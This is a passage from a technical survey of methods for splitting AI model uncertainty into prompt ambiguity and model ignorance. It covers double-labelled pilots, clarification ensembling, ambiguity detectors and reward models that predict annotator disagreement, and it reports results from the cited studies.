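Average ambiguity measured as entropy is 0.40 bits in the first group and 0.51 in the second, although measured as variance it is 0.10 in both. Ahdritz and colleagues prove more generally that two labels per output are enough to estimate average ambiguity as variance, while estimating it as entropy takes more labels per output, and the number grows with the precision required.

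Their own method works with any number of labels per output, $k$, and needs no change to training. A developer groups outputs by the model's prediction, for example all those between 60% and 65%, then samples outputs from every group and collects $k$ labels for each. Each sampled output then has a share of approvals, and the collection of shares replaces the group's single prediction. The average entropy of the shares estimates ambiguity, and the rest of the predictive entropy estimates ignorance. If the collection matched the true approval rates exactly, the ambiguity estimate would equal the group's true average ambiguity. The gap between the collection and the true rates shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many labels per output.

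Ahdritz and colleagues measured the average error of the ambiguity estimate on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion shown:

| Labels per item | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 4 | not reported | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not reported |

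An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as two labels per picture. Much of the error with few labels comes from treating the split in a small sample of verdicts as the true split. If opinion on a poem is evenly divided, two judges agree half the time, and whenever they agree the estimated entropy is zero. The estimate therefore averages 0.5 bits instead of 1. It averages 0.83 bits with five labels and 0.92 with ten. The variance formula corrects for chance agreement, so a developer with only two labels per output should use it instead.

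*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the problem using simulated worlds, such as one in which hidden factors determine whether a company defaults on its debt. Short memos reveal some of the factors, so the exact chance of each outcome given the memo can be calculated. With few labels per memo, a predictor could closely match the distribution of label shares and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

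### Using labels a developer already has

Many developers have a few labels on some outputs and none on others. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) uses these labels to estimate where a language model that grades outputs in place of experts is ignorant. The model predicts how a pool of experts would divide over each output, and a regression on the existing labels estimates how many labels that prediction is worth. The output's real labels are then added to that number. If a prediction is worth five labels, an output with ten real labels has fifteen and one with no real labels has five, so the model has more ignorance left to remove on the second, even if both predictions are equally spread out.

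Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people on whether one sentence follows from the other. When a tenth of the pairs could be sent for more labels, ranking by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by entropy. Sending the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, too close to 15.0 to tell which method is better. In the regression, the grading model's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every pair, so the ignorance ranking depended almost entirely on how many labels each pair already had. The count rule is the better one to try first because it needs no model.

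The grading model's stated confidence was no substitute. In another test, the model predicted the results of rolling weighted dice from short descriptions. When it had no information about a die, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100, and its error was nearly its highest in the test. When the description determined the result, its error was close to zero, but its confidence averaged 15.

### Running a double-labelled pilot

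The estimate assumes that the two reviewers are independent, but ordinary review procedures often violate that assumption. Suppose the second reviewer sees the first verdict, copies it 30% of the time and otherwise judges independently. On poems that divide reviewers evenly, agreement rises from 50% to 65%, and the formula wrongly attributes 30% of the variance to ignorance. Each reviewer should judge the output without seeing anyone else's verdict.

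Both judges must also come from the same population and be picked anew for each output. If half of a panel likes only rhymed verse and the other half only free verse, two judges from the same half will always agree about a poem. A developer who gave each poem to two judges from one half, chosen at random, would wrongly conclude that the uncertainty was entirely the model's ignorance. The MultiPref dataset mixes crowdworkers with degree holders, so a developer using it should compare annotators within each type. Which type to rely on is a separate decision.

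Lail points out that one label from each annotator can't separate a real difference of opinion from an annotator's own inconsistency. Having experts judge a few outputs a second time can separate the two, if enough time has passed for them to forget their first verdicts. Experts would repeat their own verdict on only 80% of outputs in the group where every judge misses the right answer 11% of the time, and on nearly all outputs where judges hold settled but opposing tastes.

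Two labels are weak evidence about any single output, because two poets will agree about a divisive poem half the time by chance. The estimate holds for groups of outputs that the model treats alike, and the choice of groups matters. Suppose a group is 40% poems and 60% proof steps, with an overall agreement rate of 80%. Splitting the group by type gives agreement rates of 50% for the poems and 100% for the proof steps, so the remaining expert time should go to the proof steps.

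Every group needs its own sample. If experts agree about 80% of the time, 250 double-labelled outputs put the agreement rate within about 5 percentage points and the ambiguity part within 0.025. That is 500 judgments for one group, which is a lot of work for a small panel. The worst-case guarantee in Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 74,000 outputs for the same precision, because it comes from a more demanding requirement on the whole collection of shares. Some labels can't be repeated because, as they note, a patient's health outcome happens only once, though two physicians can still judge the same drafted answer.

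High agreement between experts shows that the model is missing something, but more labels may not supply it. Johnson and colleagues trained a model on pairs of routes that an expert took across a frozen lake in a simple computer game. The expert always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method flagged routes across the ice as uncertain, and the model took the safe way round. More demonstrations would not have shown it where the patch was. If two physicians agree about a drafted answer because both have read the patient's chart, giving the model the chart may help more than giving it their verdicts.

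## Detecting ambiguous prompts

Experts may disagree about an answer because the prompt left out something they needed to know. If a parent asks an assistant for the right dose of a fever medicine without giving the child's age, each reviewer will judge the answer by the age they imagine. Two labels per item would reveal the disagreement, but only after the experts have done the reviews. A developer can check the prompt first by writing out several interpretations and testing whether the answer changes between them.

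### Clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this idea into a score. An ensemble of models keeps the prompt fixed and varies the model. Their method keeps the model fixed and varies the prompt:

1. A language model, the clarifier, writes several clarifications of the prompt. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification says that the country is the US, and others name other countries.
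2. The model under test answers the prompt several times with each clarification attached.
3. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing. The share of answers in each group serves as its probability.
4. The developer computes the entropy of all the answers together and splits it in two.

With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $C$ for the clarification, the split is

$$H[y \mid x] = I(y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H[y \mid x, C]\big]$$

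The first term is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification. It is high when the answer changes with the interpretation of the prompt, so it measures the prompt's ambiguity. The second term is the average entropy of the answer once the interpretation is fixed, which Hou and colleagues treat as model ignorance. In a model ensemble the meanings are reversed, so high mutual information indicates ignorance.

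| Prompt | Answers under three clarifications | Total | Ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the president of this country?" | A different, certain name for each country | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |
| A clear question the model can't answer | The same even guess among three names each time | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| The president question again | Certain for two countries, an even guess between two names for the third | 1.918 | 1.585 | 0.333 |

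The first two prompts have the same entropy, $\log_2 3$ bits, but the user could settle the first with one sentence, while the second needs someone who knows the answer.

### What the clarifier misses

Hou and colleagues tested the method with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real questions labeled by whether annotators found more than one reading. With gpt-4 writing the clarifications, the ambiguity term separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.717. Semantic entropy, the entropy of the grouped answers to the original question, reached 0.549, and an ensemble made by changing the worked examples in the prompt reached 0.536.

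When the researchers replaced gpt-4's clarifications with the human-written ones in the dataset, the AUROC rose to 0.898. The average ambiguity term for ambiguous questions rose from 0.67 to 1.52, so the generated clarifications had missed more than half of the spread. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after someone reads a Wikipedia page or two. For example, the lowest number on the FM dial depends on the country, and a clarifier that lacks this fact will not write a clarification about countries.

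Missing a possible reading of a prompt distorts the score in one of two ways. If the prompt doesn't specify a country and the model assumes the same one every time, the ambiguity and ignorance terms are both near zero and the prompt appears clear. If the model's answers vary, the variation is counted as ignorance, and the developer sends an expert a question that only the user could settle. So a detector needs much of the relevant knowledge to tell ambiguity from ignorance.

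The figure of 0.898 is a generous upper bound, because the annotators who wrote the clarifications also decided which questions were ambiguous. If a question has several human clarifications, that nearly reveals that it was labeled ambiguous.

Detection was easier on AmbigInst, a dataset of instructions that Hou and colleagues built. One instruction is to sort the objects in a table in ascending order, where the table lists size, weight, price and date of manufacture. The method scored 0.813, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy, and it scored 0.967 when given the dataset's own clarifications. However, ChatGPT wrote the ambiguous instructions and a model from the same family wrote the method's clarifications, so the second model was probably finding ambiguities of a type it produces easily. The dataset also has only 25 distinct instructions, each repeated with about 15 inputs.

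### Degrees of similarity between answers

Grouping answers forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two of them mean the same thing, which is awkward for answers like "somewhat high" and "extremely high". *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clarifications but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. Its method, Spectral Uncertainty, converts each answer to an embedding, computes the similarity of every pair of answers, scales the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix to add up to 1, and takes their entropy.

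If two clarifications each lead to one certain answer and the two answers have similarity $k$, the eigenvalues are $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$. Unrelated answers give 1 bit of ambiguity and identical answers give 0, the same values as grouping. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.81 bits and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.29 bits, whereas grouping would give either 1 or 0 in each case.

Walha and colleagues compared the methods on Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and Meta's larger Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o wrote the clarifications. The table shows their AUROC scores alongside the earlier ones for gpt-3.5-turbo.

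| Dataset | Answering model | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.549 | 0.717 | not tested |
| | Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| AmbigInst | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.660 | 0.813 | not tested |
| | Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

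The gains on AmbigInst are large, but they rest on the same few instructions. On AmbigQA, Walha and colleagues also used 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.04. The gain for Llama 4 Maverick is therefore negligible, and the gain for Phi-4 could be due to chance. The two studies used different question samples and clarifiers, so it is unclear why clarification ensembling did worse with the newer models. Still, replacing gpt-3.5-turbo with a newer model did not make subtle ambiguity easy to find.

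### Asking the model, or training a detector

The easiest way to detect an ambiguous prompt is to ask the model directly. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) uses several such prompts as baselines. One instructs the model to begin its reply with either an answer or a clarifying question. Another includes labelled examples, such as a question about the first woman to fly solo across "this ocean", which is labelled ambiguous, and the same question about the Atlantic, which is labelled clear.

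Asking small models directly whether a prompt is ambiguous works poorly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55, little better than guessing.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* that a trained detector, ARCHIVE, does better. They argue that varied answers are the wrong signal, and define a question as ambiguous only if some of its valid answers conflict under a single reading. By this definition, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be true under one reading, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together.

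ARCHIVE applies this definition in stages. A small text classifier first catches broken queries such as "what is the". For the rest, a language model proposes up to ten answers, and a second model labels each pair of answers as entailing, contradicting or neutral. Another classifier then uses the grid of labels to judge whether the query is ambiguous. Lee and colleagues also trained this classifier on grids with a planted false answer. Such an answer contradicts all the others, so the contradictions fill one row and one column, whereas real ambiguity spreads them across the grid.

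On factual questions with no supporting passage, using Qwen2.5-14B as the language model, ARCHIVE detected ambiguous questions with an F1 score of 61.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of ambiguous questions that are flagged. Simple prompting scored 3.7 because the model almost never labeled a question ambiguous. Entropy scored 49.7, but flagging every question would score the same, and the entropy rule flagged nearly all of them.

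ARCHIVE scored 89.1 across all query types when given reference passages. A prompt that asked the same model to reason step by step through Lee and colleagues' categories scored 86.7, so a good definition with some context worked nearly as well as the trained detector. However, two thirds of the ambiguous items in that benchmark are broken queries, which are easy to spot. On well-formed ambiguous questions alone, ARCHIVE scored 65.9 and the prompt 59.3.

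The benchmark also leaves out questions whose answer depends on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", because their labels would not be stable. A question about a child's dose is of the same type. A developer whose users ask such questions can't rely on either score.

### Naming the source of the uncertainty

Other methods try to name the cause of the uncertainty instead of only testing for ambiguity. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, split it into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, which is variation caused by sampling the output. They vary one thing at a time and compute the entropy of the grouped answers:

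| Source | What varies | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity | Five paraphrases of the prompt | Ask a clarifying question |
| Knowledge gaps | Five versions of the model with different adapters | Retrieve information or add training data |
| Decoding randomness | Five random samples | Change the sampling method |

Taparia and colleagues present the three numbers, which don't add up to a total, as a diagnosis. They tested whether each number predicts wrong answers. On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, input ambiguity had an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 3 and 0.76 for Gemma 3. The knowledge-gap score had an AUROC of 0.50 for both models, no better than chance. The five adapters had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably gave nearly the same answers.

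The score that Taparia and colleagues call input ambiguity is better described as a measure of sensitivity to wording. Paraphrases of "Who is the president of this country?" still don't specify the country, so if the model always answers for the US, its answers agree and the score is zero. A clear question may get a high score if the model has only partly learned the answer and responds differently to different wordings. They did not check the score against any labels of ambiguity.

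A model that writes the paraphrases can also remove the ambiguity, because it must interpret a question to reword it. Chen and colleagues tested this on questions about photographs, some of which could refer to more than one object. They changed the wording with methods that don't interpret the question, such as swapping single words for dictionary synonyms, and measured how much the answers varied. The AUROC was 0.708 with these methods and 0.637 when a language model paraphrased the questions instead. Clarification ensembling is less prone to this problem because it asks for several readings, but it fails in the same way if all the clarifications adopt one reading.

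In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collect ten answers to the unchanged prompt and ask a second model why they differ. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. A reader can infer from these answers that the model knows the facts and the question is ambiguous.

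To check the diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified each question and measured how much the uncertainty fell. On AmbigQA, it fell by 37% to 42% for questions diagnosed as ambiguous, depending on the model, and by 24% to 30% for those diagnosed as knowledge gaps. The drop was larger for the ambiguous group, as expected, but the difference was modest, probably because many questions in the second group were also ambiguous or because the clarifications gave the model useful facts.

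The second model also identifies the missing fact, which could help more with expert review than the diagnosis. For hard physics questions on which GPT-4o was uncertain, adding a short retrieved passage about the missing fact raised accuracy from 30% to 72%. For Llama 3, a much smaller model, accuracy rose only from 28% to 35%. A developer could try such a passage before asking a physicist for a label.

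### False alarms and missed cases

Clarification ensembling assumes that an unclear prompt is the only source of uncertainty that learning can't remove. But some clear prompts, such as a request for one component of the fire triangle, have several good answers, and the method counts the variation among them as ignorance. Lee and colleagues' definition handles this example correctly, since heat, fuel and oxygen don't conflict. Neither approach detects outputs whose quality is disputed. "Write a poem about autumn" is a clear request, but judges may still split evenly over the poem. A low ambiguity score therefore doesn't show that an expert's label would settle whether an output is good.

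The opposite error is finding ambiguity in a clear question. Clarifiers are told to look for different readings, so they may add conditions that no user had in mind. Small samples also inflate the ambiguity score. Suppose a model guesses evenly among five answers to a clear question, whatever the clarification, and the developer samples ten answers for each of five clarifications. The share of each answer will vary by chance between clarifications, so the ambiguity term will average more than a quarter of a bit when it should be zero. The model's ignorance therefore raises the ambiguity score, most of all on the questions it knows least about. In the test with gpt-3.5-turbo, clear questions had an average ambiguity of 0.28.

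With Gemma 3 on the photograph questions, Chen and colleagues' detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the false alarms, 22 were counting questions, where the model's answers varied because it could not count reliably. Three quarters of the test questions were ambiguous, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. If only 200 of 1,000 prompts were ambiguous, the same error rates would give about 139 correct flags and 204 false ones.

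Computation is another limit. Walha and colleagues allow up to ten clarifications with ten answers each, so one prompt can take 100 generated answers. Nan and colleagues use ten answers and one or two further calls, and ARCHIVE averages 3.3 calls per query. At up to 100 answers per prompt, checking a pool of 100,000 prompts could take 10 million answers. Checking only the 2,000 outputs that a selection rule has already shortlisted for experts would take up to 200,000.

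The shortlist allows a version of this method that takes less compute, because it needs only one reward-model score per clarification and no generated answers. For example, when asked to act as a PostgreSQL server, one response described the server and the other displayed a command prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 that a judge prefers the description. The developer then adds each clarification to the prompt in turn and scores the same two responses again. If the probability is 0.95 when the user wants a description and 0.05 when the user wants to type commands, the ambiguity is 0.714 bits. Proof step A has the same mutual-information score, but it needs review by a mathematician, while the server request needs clarification from its user. Hou and colleagues tested their method on answers, not on judgments of answers, so a developer would have to validate this version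 first.

### Do current models notice?

None of the detection scores above comes from a model released in 2026. Larger models may be better at spotting ambiguity when given clear definitions. On Lee and colleagues' four-way classification, LLaMA-2-7B scored 41 with the step-by-step prompt, while the newer and larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 77.

Tests of newer systems mostly measure whether an agent asks its user a question, which is not the same as detecting ambiguity. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from well-specified tasks and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user who has the original version. It tests Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, and records how often they ask and how much each question improves the result. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into those that ask, those that state an assumption and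 proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to the user, not doubts in the model's private reasoning.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. A developer who assumes a prompt is clear because the model asked no question will therefore miss many ambiguous prompts.

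Deleting a detail is also a good way to test a detector. A developer can take 200 clear prompts from their own product, remove a necessary detail from half, and measure how many of those the detector catches. Gaps made this way are easier to spot than the subtle ones in AmbigQA, so the test should also include real prompts where users later had to explain what they meant.

### Where a flagged prompt should go

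A developer with both several clarifications and an ensemble of reward models can split the uncertainty about an output into three parts that do add up. With $\theta$ for the model, the chain rule of information gives

$$H[y] = I(y; C) + I(y; \theta \mid C) + \mathbb{E}\big[H[y \mid \theta, C]\big]$$

The entropy of the models' predictions can be split into ambiguity in the prompt, disagreement between the models once the reading is fixed, and a remainder. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely readings. Two models both predict 90% approval under the first, but under the second, one predicts 90% and the other 10%. About 17% of the entropy then comes from ambiguity in the prompt, 30% from disagreement between the models, and 53% is the remainder. An expert can help with the disagreement, but only if the instructions say which reading to judge by. The accuracy of these estimates depends on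 the clarifier that generates the readings and on the ensemble of models.

In a live conversation, the model should ask the user to resolve the ambiguity. Hou and colleagues suggest telling the user which part of the request is unclear and offering the generated clarifications as options. Each question takes the user some effort, and asking more may not help. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the model asked more questions. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

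The developer usually can't ask the user what a stored prompt meant. If an employee or contractor wrote the prompt, that person can rewrite it. For a logged prompt, the developer can write a separate version for each plausible reading, with that reading stated in the prompt. An expert then judges an output against a stated reading, and the developer can skip the readings on which the reward models already agree.

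When the same ambiguity appears in hundreds of prompts, it is better to resolve it with a guideline than to decide each case separately. Hou and colleagues' method can clarify the instruction and the user's question separately, which helps to locate the source of the ambiguity. If the answers change when the clarifier specifies what "concise" means in the assistant's standing instructions, whoever wrote those instructions should fix them. If reviewers don't know whether to reward an assistant for asking about the child's age or for giving a range of doses, the reviewing guideline needs a rule for that choice.

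Experts can still help, because a clarifier without medical knowledge may not recognize which missing details matter. A physician can list the details that matter for all dosing questions once, such as age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, and the developer can give that list to the clarifier. Writing the list is likely to be a better use of an hour than judging sixty answers to questions that left those details out.

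## Predicting human disagreement before labelling

Checks on the prompt miss outputs whose quality is disputed, such as the autumn poem. A developer would save expert time if a model could predict from the prompt and response alone how much judges will disagree. Current predictions for responses to chat prompts are only slightly better than guessing.

### Why a small reward gap is a poor signal

The only possible sign of disagreement in an ordinary reward model's output is a small gap between the scores of two responses. But the gap should also be small when everyone thinks the responses are equally good, as with two nearly identical answers to an arithmetic question.

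Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the reward scores of two responses predicts disagreement among annotators. They trained reward models separately on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and ranked 500 held-out pairs from the smallest gap to the largest. If small gaps predicted disagreement, the ranking would have put the divisive pairs first, meaning those where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, including for two much larger published reward models, which is no better than guessing. At 0.40, the divisive pairs tended to have the larger gaps.

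The average gaps between scores explain the failure. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings from 1 to 5, scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, 1.34 when they were sharply split, and 0.86 when most called it a tie. The smallest gaps therefore mostly identify ties. Training on each annotator's label separately shrank the gaps but did not improve the ranking.

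A language model acting as judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs that people agreed about and in 76% of the divisive ones, so its ties don't reveal disagreement either.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a distribution of rewards. Their first version gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describes how much judges vary in how highly they rate it. The difference between two responses then follows a normal curve:

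$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ reflects that someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, $\rho$ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned factor.

The model turns this curve into predicted labels by cutting it into bands. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The table shows the predictions for two pairs whose responses have equal means:

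| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

A Bradley-Terry model would predict 50/50 for both pairs. The training loss here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the annotators' actual labels $p$ and the predicted ones $q$:

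$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_l p_l \log_2 \frac{p_l}{q_l}$$

Suppose four annotators split two against two, all with significant preferences. The loss is 8.5 bits for the narrow prediction and 1.1 bits for the wide one, so training widens the predicted spread for responses like these. Zhang and colleagues find divisive pairs by computing $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on 500 other pairs. The lowest values indicate the most disagreement.

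Their second version needs a rating for each response, which only HelpSteer2 has. It is a classifier, trained with the same type of loss, that predicts what share of annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5. Its measure of divisiveness is the predicted probability of a 1 times the predicted probability of a 5. This peaks at 0.25 when the predicted ratings are half 1s and half 5s. It is zero when they are all 3s, but also when they are half 2s and half 4s, so it does not detect milder splits.

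The table compares both versions with an ordinary reward model and an earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The earlier method also predicts a mean and a variance, but it learns only from which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences. Accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
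|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over five ratings | not applicable | not applicable | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Predicting the spread from all labels did not reduce accuracy. The differences between the better methods are less certain, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 if 15% of the 500 test pairs were divisive, the same share as in HelpSteer2 overall.

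### What an AUROC of 0.648 buys

An AUROC becomes easier to judge as a count of outputs. Suppose the divisiveness scores of divisive and ordinary pairs follow two normal curves of equal width, $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.648 corresponds to a distance of only 0.54 standard deviations, so the two curves overlap almost completely.

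In a queue of 1,000 pairs, 150 of them divisive, the developer flags the 200 with the highest scores. The flags catch about 52 divisive pairs, or 35% of them, along with 148 ordinary ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged pairs are divisive. The table shows how this depends on the AUROC:

| AUROC | Divisive pairs among the 200 flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 |
| 0.648 | 52 |
| 0.781 | 77 |
| 0.90 | 108 |

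Deleting the pairs flagged by the best of these models would not be worthwhile, because it would lower the share of divisive pairs in the queue only from 15% to about 12% and would also remove 148 pairs that experts might have settled. The flags are more useful to a developer who wants contested cases, for example to write a policy. Finding 50 divisive pairs would require labelling about 190 flagged pairs, compared with 330 chosen at random.

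A stricter cut-off would raise the share of divisive cases in the selection, to a third of the top 5% under the same assumptions. Zhang and colleagues tried such a cut on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model grades the answers. They averaged the classifier's scores over responses from five leading models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them, some responses complied while others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. They did not read a random 50 for comparison, and they judged the causes themselves without collecting new votes, so the result doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

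### Why preferences alone do not fix the spread

More preference data might seem the obvious way to improve these models, but simple win-or-lose labels contain surprisingly little information about variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse the model in which

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

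A response wins 92% of the time if it leads by 1 point and both responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, or if it leads by 4 points and both standard deviations are 2. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction, so the right scale can't be determined from win-or-lose labels, however many there are.

A common scale factor would not change how responses rank by spread. The formula has a second weakness that matters more for finding divisive pairs. When the two means are equal, it gives 50% whatever the standard deviations are, so the spread cannot be inferred from an even split alone. The model has to infer a response's spread from comparisons with clearly better or worse responses, and a response often appears in only one comparison. Zhang and colleagues' bands help with both weaknesses, because a wider spread predicts fewer ties and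 more significant preferences. This probably explains much of their advantage over the method that used only winners.

Fang and colleagues add what they call anchors. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and one for a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

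The shares of judges who put a response above each of two thresholds determine its mean and standard deviation. With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that 84% of judges put above the low threshold and 16% put above the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 2. Training minimises the loss on preferences, using the share of annotators who preferred each response, plus a weighted loss on the anchor labels, which sort responses into three classes from bad to good.

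Models with anchors did better on several benchmarks. When trained on MultiPref with a 3-billion-parameter language model, a Bradley-Terry model chose the better response in 71.7% of RewardBench pairs. A mean-and-variance model did so in 73.2% of pairs without anchors and in 78% to 82% with them. Half of the anchor labels produced most of the gain. Without anchors, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, a sign that the model had not learned the spread as a separate property. The gains were smaller on the PPE-P benchmark, where one anchored model trained on MultiPref scored lower than Bradley-Terry (58.2% against 59.3%).

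The main experiments measure accuracy, calibration and the quality of the language models trained afterwards, so they don't show that anchors help to find divisive outputs. The anchor labels also came from an existing reward model or from language-model judges, not from people. A single scorer gives each response one fixed score, so its labels contain no disagreement between judges, and the spread a model learns from them is closer to how hard that scorer is to predict. Some of the gain in accuracy may be knowledge copied from the scorer. Labels from several people would avoid both problems, and a developer could collect them by adding two questions to the review form, asking whether the response is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

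### Forecasting the disagreement itself

A model can also predict disagreement directly, without predicting a reward. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* to find patients who needed a second opinion. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes. A grade of 3 or above means that the patient needs a specialist. On more than 20% of the photographs, some doctors gave a grade below 3 and others gave 3 or above.

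They compared two methods. The first trains a classifier to predict how the grades will be distributed and then calculates the disagreement from its prediction. The second trains a model on the observed disagreement itself, for instance the probability that two of a photograph's grades differ:

$$U = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $l$. The two methods would give the same answer if the model had all the information the doctors had, but only the doctors had the patient's history and symptoms. Raghu and colleagues prove that in this case the classifier overestimates disagreement on average, while the direct method does not.

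The reason is the split of variance that two labels per item made possible. In the earlier group with 50% predicted approval, two reviewers agree 80% of the time. The classifier would forecast disagreement on $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 50\%$ of these outputs, while a direct model trained on pairs of verdicts should learn the actual rate of 20%. Half the difference is 0.15, the same figure for model ignorance that the agreement rate gave. A developer could therefore train both models on the same double-labelled outputs, then use the direct forecast to measure ambiguity and the excess of the classifier's forecast to measure ignorance. Raghu and colleagues used the direct forecast only to find disagreement, so this use of the difference would need its own test.

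The direct method was better throughout, though its margins on the doctors' grades were modest. Its AUROC for finding photographs that doctors graded differently was 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best classifier. When the target was the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences, the figures were 0.748 and 0.706. The gap was much larger in an artificial test that blurred ordinary pictures to make their labels unreliable. On photographs of house numbers, the direct method scored 0.880 and the classifier 0.758.

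Few photographs had more than one grade, and the same would be true of most expert-labelled data. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the whole collection, froze it, and trained a small network on its internal representation using only the photographs with more than one grade. This predicted variance with an AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.729 for training the large network directly. The same method should work for a small head on a frozen reward model.

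They then tested both methods on a smaller set of photographs that specialists had graded, often more than ten to a photograph. Three doctors had also discussed each photograph and agreed on a final grade. The direct forecasts of how far individual grades differed from this consensus had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual differences, about as good as estimates based on five doctors' grades. The classifier's forecasts were about as good as estimates based on four doctors' grades.

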